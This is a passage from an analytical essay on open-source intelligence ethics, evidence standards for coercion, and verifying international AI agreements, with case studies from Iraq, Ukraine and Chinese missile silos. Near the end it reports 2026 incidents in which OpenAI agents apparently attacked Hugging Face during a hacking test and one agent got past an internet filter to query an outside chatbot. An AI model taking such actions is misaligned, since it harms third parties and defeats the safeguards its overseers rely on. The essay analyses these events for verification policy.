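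Web pages disappear, so investigators should save copies early. The minimum for use in court is the page's address, its source code and a dated capture of the whole page. OHCHR also recommends recording a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. If someone later changes even a single pixel of a saved image, the software will produce a different hash. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the investigator saved it, but not that the content was authentic.

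Corroboration must come from outside the item being checked. Investigators should test rival explanations and report gaps, uncertainties and any evidence against their conclusion. A range with a stated probability expresses uncertainty better than a word like "likely", which readers interpret in different ways.

OHCHR recommends giving people a way to report mistakes, and SPJ tells journalists in its code to correct theirs promptly and prominently. OHCHR also says that openness about funding helps others judge whether an investigation is independent. Under the SPJ code, journalists should disclose any conflict of interest they can't avoid.

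Protecting people can mean leaving out true information. Under the SPJ code, legal access to information doesn't by itself justify publishing it. Sometimes the right choice is not to do the work at all. Citizen Evidence Lab's *Ten questions we’re asking about ethics, data, and open source research* (2020) describes how civilians in besieged Aleppo asked a team to use satellite images to plot an escape route. The team concluded that it had no way to identify and verify a route and explain the risks to the civilians.

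PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) objects that the Berkeley Protocol "reads like a law" and is of little use to journalists. OHCHR acknowledges that the protocol's requirements may be stricter than those of ordinary journalism. A researcher updating 99 data center entries can't treat each one as a criminal case. But saving a dated copy of a permit takes minutes, and the copy could matter years later if the site became the subject of a treaty dispute.

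### How *The Gray Spectrum* was made

In July 2019, the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, a US policy organization, and the research group Open Nuclear Network brought analysts, journalists and satellite companies together in Boulder, Colorado. Participants practiced working through one another's real dilemmas with a ten-step method from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. The method starts with the facts and the people affected, compares the options against several ethical standards, and ends with a review of the outcome.

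Two days after the tsunami that caused the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, an analyst obtained a satellite image showing much worse damage than the Japanese government's evacuation zone implied. She believed she might be the only person who had it, and she had four hours to decide what to do. Publishing could warn residents, but it could also cause panic and hinder rescuers. She sent the information privately to contacts in several governments and nongovernmental organizations. This avoided a panic, but it left residents dependent on officials to pass on the warning.

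Other participants had worried about revealing troop movements or helping a country fix problems in its nuclear program. When the organizers asked what resources could help with such decisions, most participants didn't know of any.

The Stanley Center later commissioned interviews with 20 analysts and eight journalists for *Feeling the Burden* (2022). Most of the analysts said they used no particular ethical framework. When asked about ethics, interviewees sometimes answered by describing how carefully they checked their facts. Checking facts isn't enough to prevent harm, because publishing a correct address can still put someone in danger.

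Training has improved somewhat since then. FAS's *Training the next generation of nuclear analysts* describes a July 2025 course for more than two dozen people that included ethics teaching from the Stanley Center.

### Which codes bind anyone

| Code | Intended users | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Protocol | Human rights and war crimes investigators | Nobody, though courts may give poorly preserved evidence less weight |
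| *The Gray Spectrum* | Nuclear and security analysts | Nobody |
| SPJ code | Journalists | Nobody by law, though a newsroom can require it |
| Mapping professionals' code | People who work with geographic data | Mostly voluntary |
| Open Nuclear Network's code | Its own staff | Employees, as a condition of their jobs |

Laws on privacy, defamation and copyright apply even to investigators who have never read a professional code. Of these codes, only Open Nuclear Network's is designed to have direct consequences for careless analysts. The group also planned to have colleagues and trusted outsiders challenge its findings before publication, according to the Stanley Center's *Ethics in the Age of OSINT Innocence* (2020).

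The Stanley Center found little evidence that codes alone improve behavior. Some participants in its workshop thought certain codes were little more than branding. Codes probably work better when employers enforce them and colleagues discuss real cases.

### The Syrian textile factory

In 2006, an unconfirmed report in the Kuwaiti media, citing Western European intelligence agencies, claimed that relatives of Syria's president were involved in secret nuclear work at Al-Hasakah, in the country's northeast. According to a November 2011 article from the Carnegie Endowment, experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) thought from 2009 that a site there, seen in aerial photographs, resembled plans for a centrifuge plant that Libya had intended to build. The resemblance appeared to support the rumor, but it didn't show what was in the buildings.

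The suspicion became public in 2011. That October, Arms Control Wonk (2011) compared photographs of the site, concluded that it was most likely the Hasaka Spinning Factory, and invited readers to check. A student found documents in Arabic, and a follow-up post, *Hasaka Spinning Factory Revisited* (2011), called the site "almost certainly a textile factory today", which left open what it had been built for.

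The Associated Press spread the story much further on November 1. Citing unnamed officials, it reported that the site added to suspicions that Syria had worked with A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology to Libya. It also said that the buildings seemed to hold a cotton-spinning plant and that investigators had found no sign of nuclear production there.

A reader using the name "b" pointed out on the blog that the factory had reportedly used East German spinning machines before replacing them in the early 2000s. The reader challenged a German journalist, Paul-Anton Krüger, to investigate. Arms Control Wonk then published Krüger's report, with confirmation that the site had always been a textile factory. A factory equipped by East Germany almost certainly dated from before 1990, so its builders couldn't have copied a Libyan plan from about 2000.

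The IAEA's experts were wrong about the factory, but Syria did have a secret nuclear program, as they had suspected. In September 2026, the IAEA concluded that the former government had failed to report a reactor under construction, a fuel fabrication plant and a nuclear material storage site. Al-Monitor (2026) mentions no centrifuge plant in its account of the unreported sites.

### Three hard cases

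Before publishing, an analyst can cover the codes' main concerns by asking whether the finding is true, who would gain from its publication, who would be harmed, whether less detail would be enough, and who should be told first.

Suppose an investigator finds a satellite image of an unannounced building with dense cooling equipment inside a military base. She first needs to know that the image is real. Taipei Times (2026) reports that an Iranian newspaper posted a picture of a supposedly destroyed US radar in Qatar, and that researchers identified the picture as an AI-altered image of a base in Bahrain. Buying the image directly from a satellite company makes such deception much less likely. Even a real image would show only that the base probably has a data center. She would need other evidence to say that the armed forces use it for AI.

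The public and any treaty partners would benefit from knowing about the site, but so might a rival government, especially if it had planted the tip. Publication could also disrupt negotiations or help an attacker. One analyst interviewed by the Stanley Center found an undeclared expansion of Iran's nuclear activities and published the finding even though officials wanted it withheld. Inspectors later got access to that site. Another analyst accidentally discovered a US and allied military operation in Africa and agreed not to reveal it. That decision is easier to defend than withholding news of a data center would be, because the secrecy protected people during a temporary operation, while a data center may stand for decades.

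The analyst could give the site's general location and a range for its capacity without showing the layout of the base. If a treaty covered the site, she should tell the inspectors first and set a publication date, so that a requested delay couldn't become permanent. Without a treaty, she should ask the government for comment. She should then publish, describing the building as a probable data center unless she has evidence of what it does.

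Suppose an engineer stops publishing papers, and an analyst thinks he has left his university to join a secret AI project. But his record in the publication database may be mixed up with someone else's, or he may be ill. Readers would gain little from his name, and publishing it could draw the attention of spies or the police to him. It would usually be enough to report that several specialists have left one laboratory, provided that the group is too large for readers to identify him. The analyst would normally check with the engineer first, but a message from a foreign researcher could put him at risk. If nobody can contact him safely, she should leave his name out.

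The third case involves a company suspected of moving restricted chips. Shipping records show that it received thousands of them, but the analyst can't find a data center with enough power to run them. The chips might be in storage, at another company's site, or in a country where they were legal when they arrived. An accurate report would help regulators and the public, but it would also help the company's competitors.

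An investigator interviewed by the Stanley Center had named the sole shareholder of a company suspected of evading sanctions, and later wondered whether that was appropriate. In the chip case, the company's name is essential, but the names of its clerks and freight agents usually aren't. If a shipment is about to leave, the analyst should tell the export authorities first. Otherwise, she should send the company specific questions and give it reasonable time to answer. She can then report the gap between the company's purchases and its known power supply without calling it a smuggler.

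### Objections to the codes

Notifying a subject may give it time to hide evidence, depending on what the evidence is. A subject can't move a large data center in a week, and the analyst can save web pages and buy images before making contact. Chips are easier to move. Smugglers took about 2,400 H100s out of a Malaysian data center within weeks of their arrival, so in such cases it makes sense to tell the authorities first. If the authorities are protecting the subject, the analyst may instead have to ask for comment shortly before publication, even though this leaves the subject less time to reply.

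Codes can also favor established groups. Large newspapers have lawyers and ethics staff, while the freelancers the Stanley Center interviewed had no such support. Some interviewees feared that formal rules would create gatekeepers. Workshop participants had suggested that funders favor applicants who had taken ethics training, which could add to this problem unless the training was free. In the Hasaka case, a student and a pseudonymous reader helped correct the suspicion, and strict gatekeeping could exclude people like them. Judging work by its evidence instead of its author's credentials would be a good response. Saving sources and correcting mistakes cost very little, but legal advice and expert review cost more. Small groups would need to share reviewers or get help paying for them.

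Anonymous analysts can ignore a professional code, but newsrooms and inspectors can refuse to rely on a claim unless they can check the evidence. This requirement works for official decisions but not for social media, where the false radar picture received millions of views. It also doesn't justify banning anonymous work, since the reader "b" provided a useful lead about the spinning machines without giving a real name.

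### Epoch AI and the Associated Press

| Practice | Epoch AI | Associated Press |
|---|---|---|
| Corroboration | Compares images, permits and company statements | Requires reporters to verify claims and limits the use of unnamed sources |
| Uncertainty | Publishes numerical error ranges for many estimates | Usually explains uncertainty in words |
| Correction | Describes its Fairwater cooling error in its methodology | Requires prompt, clear corrections |
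| Funding | Names major donors, but disclosed OpenAI's role in FrontierMath late | Discloses foundation support and says it keeps editorial control |
| Comment from subjects | Not mentioned in its data center methodology | Requires a serious effort to reach people and organizations it criticizes |

Epoch AI follows the codes more closely on uncertainty, while AP has clearer rules on seeking comment from the subjects of a report. Asking for comment matters more when Epoch AI names a likely user of a site than when it counts visible cooling fans. A company might correct a mistaken identification, though it could also deny a true one.

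Epoch AI and AP both use AI tools. Epoch AI uses them to find more precise addresses, locate and search permit databases, and look for company statements, though it also does some searching and inspection manually. In its 2023 guidance, AP told journalists to treat generative AI output as unvetted source material.

Under the Berkeley Protocol, investigators should record which tools they used, and users or developers must be able to explain automated processes in court. Nobody can fully explain why a language model selected one permit over another. This is a smaller problem when the model only finds a document, because a person can read the original and save it. Checking the permit can reveal that a model misread a generator's capacity, but not that it overlooked another permit, so analysts should also test the tool on sites whose permits they have already found by hand. Epoch AI's methodology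 doesn't give an error rate for its AI searches.

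## Public evidence and secret intelligence as grounds for coercion

A research group can correct a mistaken estimate of a data center after publishing it, but a government that bombs the building because of the same mistake can't undo the damage. Before a government sanctions, sabotages or attacks a foreign AI project, it usually wants other states to join in, or at least not to side with the target. It therefore needs evidence that foreigners will believe, but its best evidence is often secret.

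### Why governments hold back their proof

Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to expose another state's violations but hold back because the evidence would reveal how they got it. In *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations*, published by Good Authority, they explain that a target that learns how a rival is watching it can stop using phones, build underground or imprison the informant. Leaving out those details protects the source, but then foreigners can't see how the rival reached its conclusion.

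Presidents have resolved this dilemma in different ways. In 1960, Dwight Eisenhower had spy-plane photographs showing that the Soviet Union was not ahead in missiles, but he kept them secret and let Americans go on worrying. In 1962, John F. Kennedy released photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, although this did considerable harm to future spying. But he didn't release everything. According to War on the Rocks, the world learned only later that the United States and Britain had also relied on Oleg Penkovsky, an officer in Soviet military intelligence.

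An international organization can ease the dilemma by examining and acting on secret evidence without publishing it. According to PoliSciData's summary of Carnegie and Carson's results, states shared more intelligence with the IAEA after it became better at protecting secrets, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Few countries have had nuclear programs, so other causes of the decline are hard to rule out. The arrangement also gives the states that supply intelligence some influence over what the agency investigates. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton 2014) describes sharing as risky for both sides but critical to verification.

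Commercial satellite images offer another way to present evidence publicly without exposing secret sources. In 2021, FAS used them to find more than 100 suspected missile silos under construction in western China. The US military command responsible for nuclear weapons then all but confirmed the finding on Twitter. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* suggests that the command had probably known about the silos for some time and could now discuss them without exposing its own satellites.

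The dilemma has already arisen over AI. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) quotes a senior US official as saying that DeepSeek trained a model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia. The official wouldn't say how the government knew. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) had relayed a similar claim in December, also from unnamed sources. Readers can't tell whether the two reports rest on independent sources or the same intelligence.

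### Iraq in 2003

On February 5, 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council. Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* points out that the case rested on the threat from Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs. Powell played intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs and described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March and found no stockpiles. Arms Control Wonk's *Iraq’s missing WMD, written at the time* quotes David Kay, who had led the search, as saying "we were almost all wrong".

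The claim about mobile laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi defector known as Curveball. Outsiders didn't know who he was, so they couldn't question him or look into his past. UN inspectors discredited his account that February by visiting a site he had described. A US commission later found that satellite images had already shown a wall blocking the route he said the trucks took. Intelligence analysts had speculated that Iraq put up the wall temporarily to deceive them.

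One of Powell's photographs showed trucks at an Iraqi munitions depot, which he called decontamination vehicles and treated as a sign of chemical weapons. State Department analysts had warned before the speech that such trucks carried water and could have legitimate uses. Nine days after it, the chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, told the council that the activity at the depot could just as easily have been routine. A commercial photograph of the depot would have been just as ambiguous.

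Outsiders were better able to check documents. Powell had praised a British government report on how Iraq deceived inspectors. Within days, Glen Rangwala, a lecturer at Cambridge, showed that long passages came from published articles, including one by a graduate student. This was almost the reverse of intelligence laundering, because the British government had passed off public material as intelligence.

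The IAEA exposed a more serious deception when the United States gave it documents about an alleged Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. According to New Statesman, the agency established in less than a day that they were fake. One bore the supposed signature of an official who had left office more than ten years earlier, which anyone could have looked up once they had seen the document.

Publishing part of the evidence also misled people. In 2004, the Carnegie Endowment compared the secret US intelligence estimate on Iraq with the version the CIA had released publicly. Some changes presumably protected sources, but others made the intelligence agencies seem more confident and united than they were.

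Besides better public evidence, inspections offered an alternative to relying on secret claims. Sanctions and Security (2003), a review dated the day after Powell's speech, observed that the United States had collected much of his information before inspections resumed in late November 2002. Inspectors could therefore have followed it up. After the US-led coalition had searched for nine months, the Carnegie Endowment concluded that the inspectors had been finding what was there.

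### Ukraine in 2022

The US and British warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine were correct, and outsiders could check more of the evidence. A *Guardian* investigation based on over 100 interviews, reprinted in the Taipei Times (2026), includes officials' accounts of how the two countries learned of the plan. The Russian news site The Insider reports in its summary of the investigation that the US and Britain relied on commercial satellite images, intercepted military communications and indirect signs such as the recruitment of reservists. Two sources said the key details came from intercepts of the Russian General Staff's main planning directorate.

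From November 2021, newspapers published commercial images of Russian troops gathering near Ukraine's border. Analysts compared them with videos of military trains that Russians had posted online. When Russia announced in mid-February that some units were returning to base, newer images showed continued activity near Ukraine. On February 18, Russian-backed separatist leaders posted videos ordering an emergency evacuation of civilians, but data in the files showed that they had recorded them two days earlier.

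The public could not check other claims. On February 3, US officials said that Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war. When a reporter asked for the evidence, the State Department's spokesman said he had just delivered it. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* noted the risk that people would stop believing such warnings if officials issued them too often.

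The images couldn't show whether Vladimir Putin meant to use the troops. France and Germany thought he was bluffing to pressure Ukraine. France's ambassador in Kyiv told the *Guardian* that his country had the same data but interpreted it differently, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. In Aktuálně.cz's *Svědectví ukazují krutou pravdu*, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, recalls that he found the evidence overwhelming, but the allies were convinced an invasion made no sense. The memory of Iraq also hurt American credibility. One European foreign minister reminded the US secretary of state that he had believed the Americans in 2003.

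The United States and Britain themselves wrongly expected Russia to take over Ukraine quickly. Anyone could count tanks from above, but it was much harder to judge how well either army would fight.

| Official claim | What public evidence settled before the war | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had mobile biological laboratories | Almost nothing | Whether the defector was telling the truth |
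| Iraq was deceiving inspectors | That the British report was partly copied | Whether Iraq had hidden weapons |
| Iraq had sought uranium from Niger | That the documents were fake, once the IAEA had them | Whether there was other evidence |
| Russia was massing troops near Ukraine | Where many of the troops were, and that their numbers were growing | What orders they had |
| Russia would invade | Nothing directly | Putin's intentions |

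### Deterrence by sabotage

Evidence about another country's intentions would matter even more under a proposal by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Under this arrangement, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, if one state tries to use AI to dominate the others, or risks losing control of it, its rivals sabotage the project.

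The sabotage could escalate. A rival would start with spying, then secretly interfere with training, for example by making chips fail more often. It could then move to open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, and then to physical attacks. In the most extreme case, it might threaten targets unrelated to AI.

The rival would need evidence of what the project was for to have good grounds for sabotage. Otherwise, it might sabotage a data center that only serves ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this danger and say that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a site and report only whether it was following the rules.

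Each rival would judge the evidence for itself. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project if "any" rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk. Mistakes therefore become more likely as the number of rivals grows. If five rivals each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly seeing a project as dangerous, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41 percent. If they all read the same public report, their judgements wouldn't be fully independent, but a single error in the report could alarm all five at once.

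Secret sabotage avoids the disclosure dilemma, because a state that denies responsibility doesn't have to convince anyone. But nobody else can check its evidence. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so the victim may not realize that a rival has punished it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the threat of sabotage alone might lead countries to police themselves. That would work only if they knew which projects their rivals considered provocative.

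### Action against violators under the draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty has a more formal process. A party that suspects a violation first asks the accused state for an explanation, which is due within five days. If this doesn't resolve the matter, the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can help settle it. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes.

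A state can also act without the council's recommendation. Under Article XII, it needs "credible evidence" that someone is working toward superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Outside emergencies, the state should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Countries that never signed the treaty can be targets too.

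Article XII doesn't define credible evidence. The acting state must publish a statement that identifies its targets and explains when it will stop, but it doesn't have to publish its proof. It could therefore name a data center, describe the forbidden work there and keep its intercepts secret, much as Powell withheld the identity of his source.

The council reviews each action, but the review may come too late to save a building or the people inside. It would also be awkward for a council dominated by two countries to judge one of them. If the review required consensus, as challenge inspections do, either country could block a finding against itself.

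Other countries might not accept the council's verdict. Scher and colleagues base the right to act on the UN Charter's provision for self-defense, but that provision refers to an armed attack. In 1981, the Security Council condemned Israel for bombing an unfinished Iraqi reactor that Israel considered a future threat.

### How much a warning sign proves

The strength of a warning sign depends on how common violations are and how often lawful sites produce the same sign. Suppose that 5 percent of suspected sites are running a forbidden project. A test based on images and power records flags 80 percent of those sites, but it also flags 10 percent of the lawful ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged site is in violation is

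(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 30%

Out of 1,000 suspected sites, 50 would be in violation, and the test would flag 40 of them. It would also flag 95 of the 950 lawful sites, so most of the flagged sites would be lawful. If the false-alarm rate were 1 percent instead of 10, the test would flag only nine or ten lawful sites, and the chance that a flagged site was in violation would rise to about 81 percent. Improving the detection rate would help much less, because even if the test caught every violation, a 10 percent false-alarm rate would keep that chance at about 34 percent.

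A 30 percent chance that a site is unlawful is a very good reason to inspect it, but if every site with an 81 percent chance were bombed, almost one target in five would be lawful. Reaching 95 percent would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.2 percent. Proving that a test was this accurate would take a trial on about 1,350 lawful sites with no false alarms, which is more sites than Pilz and Heim's highest estimate of the number of data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide in 2023.

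A second test with the same error rates would raise the chance from 30 to about 77 percent if its errors were independent of the first test's. A second report based on the same image would leave it at 30 percent.

The starting assumption matters too. With the 10 percent false-alarm rate, someone who initially thought a violation was 50 percent likely would end up 89 percent sure, compared with 30 percent for someone who started at 5 percent. This helps explain why France reached a different conclusion from the United States in 2022 with the same data. It also helps explain the mistake over Iraq, which had hidden weapons programs before. Officials who therefore expected it to do so again needed little evidence to feel certain.

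### Why a picture of a large building rarely justifies force

A picture is evidence of a forbidden project only if what it shows is more likely when the project exists than when it doesn't. Cooling towers are about as likely at a data center used to answer customers' questions as at one used to train a forbidden model. If an analyst thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a declared data center is training a forbidden model, a picture of its cooling towers should leave that estimate at about 5 percent.

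A picture of an undeclared site is more useful, because it may show that the owner has broken the reporting rules. But Article XII requires establishing that someone there is working toward superintelligence, and a reporting violation doesn't establish that.

The reactor that Israel bombed in Syria in September 2007 shows that a strike may need much more evidence than commercial satellite images can provide. Afterward, the Institute for Science and International Security found the site in such images and suggested that a tall, square building near the Euphrates might have been a reactor, but the building's exterior couldn't settle the question. In April 2008, the US government released photographs taken inside, which showed parts of a reactor under construction. Photographs couldn't provide equally convincing evidence of a forbidden AI project because they can't show what its software was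 doing.

States also usually have time to investigate a large data center while it is under construction. A state that spots one early can ask for an explanation or an inspection before it opens. Waiting is riskier once the chips are running, since a large site could finish a forbidden training run within hours.

### Whether public evidence restrains coercion or makes it easier

Public evidence could restrain governments by exposing weak claims before they act on them. It could also make coercion easier, because a doubtful claim may sound more convincing when an independent group publishes an image that seems to support it. *Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos, 2021) found evidence for both effects. In its survey experiments, commercial satellite images weakened or strengthened the effect of government claims on public opinion, depending on what the images showed.

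Public evidence exposed weak claims about Iraq but didn't prevent the war. Rangwala identified the copied report more than a month before the invasion, and about two weeks before it, the IAEA announced that the Niger documents were fake. These discoveries may have strengthened opposition in the Security Council, where the United States and Britain gave up seeking a resolution authorizing the invasion. But France and Germany were already opposed, and the United States was willing to go ahead without the council. Exposing a weak claim restrains a government only if it needs support from people who care whether the claim is true.

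Ukraine provides some support for the other view, since commercial images made the American warnings more believable without exposing the intercepts. But the images didn't convince the main European allies that Russia would invade. Western governments imposed their heaviest sanctions only after the invasion, which was obvious without intelligence. The images would also have looked much the same if Putin had been bluffing, so they could have supported a false warning equally well.

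John Bolton's use of the satellite images of Parchin, in Iran, is a clearer example of a doubtful claim gaining support. The images were also consistent with ordinary munitions work.

Exposing a weak claim doesn't always favor restraint. After President Trump said in 2018 that North Korea was no longer a nuclear threat, researchers published commercial images of 13 hidden missile bases, undermining a claim that had supported diplomacy. In their *Good Authority* article on the Chinese silos, Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos warn that if such discoveries stir up public opinion, they can push leaders toward confrontation.

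The American claim about DeepSeek could gain support the same way the claim about Parchin did. If an independent group published a picture of a large new data center in Inner Mongolia, many readers would probably find the claim more believable. But DeepSeek reportedly also plans to build a cluster of 160,000 Huawei chips there. China can lawfully make those chips, and the cluster would also need a large building.

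## Whether open watching replaces state espionage

If outsiders could establish which chips a building in Inner Mongolia holds and what they compute, foreign governments would have less reason to spy on it. But spies might use published findings to decide where to look, or the watched state might respond by hiding more, which would invite more spying.

| Relation | What follows a public finding | Signs outsiders could see |
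|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Governments act on it without gathering secret evidence | Inspectors open and close cases on public evidence alone |
| Cueing | Agencies or inspectors look at the site more closely | Inspection requests that cite the finding |
| Provocation | The watched state conceals more, and its rivals spy more | New secrecy rules, camouflage or espionage arrests soon after publication |

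The best measure would be how many satellites and agents each government assigns to foreign AI projects, but governments keep this secret. The public signs are ambiguous, since fewer arrests could mean either less spying or better spying. Open watching can also replace some espionage while prompting more. For example, publishing an AI project's address might save an agency a nationwide search but lead it to recruit someone who works there.

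In 2023, China restricted foreign access to its databases. If American research prompted the restrictions, this is the closest example of open watching provoking more state espionage, but nobody has shown that the United States spied more as a result.

### What the AI proposals expect of each source

Proposals for checking AI agreements often list satellite images as a national method, although anyone can buy them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) counts remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence as national technical means, because a state can use them with little or no access to the country it suspects. Yet one of its examples of remote sensing comes from a private group, Open Nuclear Network, which used commercial images to study China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. Energy monitoring is closer to spying, since it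 may depend on stolen power grid data.

Later proposals divide the work differently. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart prefer chip tracking to searching for data centers. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues group satellite images with intelligence operations as "unilateral" techniques.

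| Proposal | Open sources and images | Insiders | National intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verification methods for international AI agreements* | Images are one of five national methods | Whistleblowers are another | Collects stolen grid data, among other things |
| Scher and Thiergart | A supplement to tracking chips | Whistleblowers and interviews, usable now | Looks for secret, more capable models |
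| Baker and colleagues | Supplements only | Two of six main layers | One of six main layers |
| Harack and colleagues | Show the broad shape of a state's activity | Quick to set up, but too unreliable to rely on alone | Double-checks declarations |
| Scher and colleagues | Help locate chips | Legal protection and asylum | A key source for the whole treaty |

The main disagreement is over insiders. Baker and colleagues say each of their six layers could verify compliance by itself if fully implemented. But they call the effectiveness of whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work "unclear", so Harack and colleagues seem right to be more cautious.

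*How to Catch a GPU* compares these five proposals and three others. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, six of the eight use satellites to look for hidden chips, five protect whistleblowers, and two use cyber or signals intelligence. The last count is probably too low, because it leaves out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft treaty, and the treaty's commentary includes signals collection among national technical means. Their table also has no row for permits, news reports or company documents, although they discuss public documents elsewhere.

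The draft treaty is written on the assumption that spying will continue. The United States and China would each run a separate verification effort built on their intelligence agencies, and the treaty's technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned. Scher and colleagues believe both would insist on doing their own analysis. The treaty would also forbid states to interfere with one another's national technical means, such as satellites, but that ban probably wouldn't protect a spy who bribed an engineer.

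Public evidence could still narrow the search. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. In the earlier example of 1,000 suspected sites, a test based on images and power records flagged 135, so inspecting them all would take almost seven years. Governments would have to pick the 20 most likely sites each year, probably using secret intelligence, so cueing could give spies more work.

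### How nuclear inspectors combine their sources

The IAEA compares what a state declares with its own measurements, satellite images, open sources such as scientific papers, and information from other governments. Much of its evidence depends on access to nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues cite more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals at these sites.

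Open sources have sometimes led inspectors to a violation. In 2004, IAEA analysts noticed that staff of Egypt's atomic energy authority had published papers describing work that Egypt had not reported. Egypt let inspectors follow up, and they confirmed several failures to report.

In other cases, governments supplied the lead. In September 2009, the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant only days earlier, but Western intelligence agencies had watched the site for years. Private analysts identified the site in commercial images after the announcement. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies.

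Inspectors' own measurements can also start a case. In 1992, their samples suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. American satellite images then helped direct the IAEA to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused to let inspectors into the sites, and neither the samples nor the images could replace a visit.

### The Chinese missile silos

In June 2021, Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth of the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California, found 119 probable missile silos under construction near Yumen in northwestern China. They searched commercial satellite images for dome-shaped shelters like those over silos at a known Chinese training site. In July, FAS reported a second field near Hami, and in August an analyst at a US Air Force research institute described a third.

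After the second discovery, US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, wrote on Twitter that the public had discovered "what we have been saying all along" about a growing threat. In August, its commander, Admiral Charles Richard, suggested that people who enjoyed looking at commercial images of China keep looking. These remarks imply that the government already knew about the silos, but they don't show when it learned of each field, and the command had an interest in seeming well informed.

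If the command already knew, the discovery did not replace any American spying. It was much more useful to governments without spy satellites and to legislators and journalists, who could now check the claim themselves. Replacing espionage with open sources may therefore be more realistic for smaller parties to an AI agreement than for the United States or China. Baker and colleagues suggest that these smaller countries could rely on the two powers to watch each other, and public evidence would make them less dependent on either.

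The analysts were right about the scale of construction. In 2023, the Pentagon estimated that the three fields held at least 300 silos. But the images couldn't show how many silos would hold missiles.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that it had suffered a cyberattack. Four days later, OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28.

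OpenAI announced a wider pause in September after an agent got past an internet filter on September 20 and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

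| Claim | What an outsider could check | What required access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | The attack, through Hugging Face's disclosure | Which agents took part, and why |
| Some reinforcement learning stopped for two weeks | The announcement and its date | Which training jobs stopped, and when |
| The largest run waited until August 28 | Only that OpenAI said so | When the run started and which chips it used |
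| Tool use by the most capable models stopped | Whether public products still offered tools | Use inside the company |
| Training would resume only with better safeguards | Any safeguards OpenAI described | Whether they worked and were in place first |

Outside evidence was most useful in the case in the first row, where Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. But the details came from an investigation of the agents' behavior, and satellite images or permits could not have supplied them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

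Satellite images would have been little help in checking the pauses either. Epoch AI's latest sharp image of OpenAI's site in Abilene was from July, before both pauses. Even daily images might not have shown whether training had stopped, because OpenAI could have used the same chips to serve customers during a pause. Reinforcement learning also involves running the model on many tasks, so from outside it may look much like ordinary use.

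A foreign government that wanted to confirm the pauses would have needed OpenAI's cooperation, an insider or a successful hack. OpenAI has since pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company, matching a commitment by Anthropic. These evaluators could check training records, but Chinese officials might not trust people chosen by an American company. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would supply such auditors themselves.

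The pauses are a hard test because OpenAI set the terms and did not design them for outsiders to check. A treaty could define a pause differently.

### Would outsiders find enough?

Open watching could replace spying only if outsiders could find nearly all the computing that matters, but Epoch AI estimates that its catalog still covers less than half of the world's total. Ownership records cover more. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further tracing to leave about a million chips unexplained, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is not very reassuring, because a million H100s would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000.

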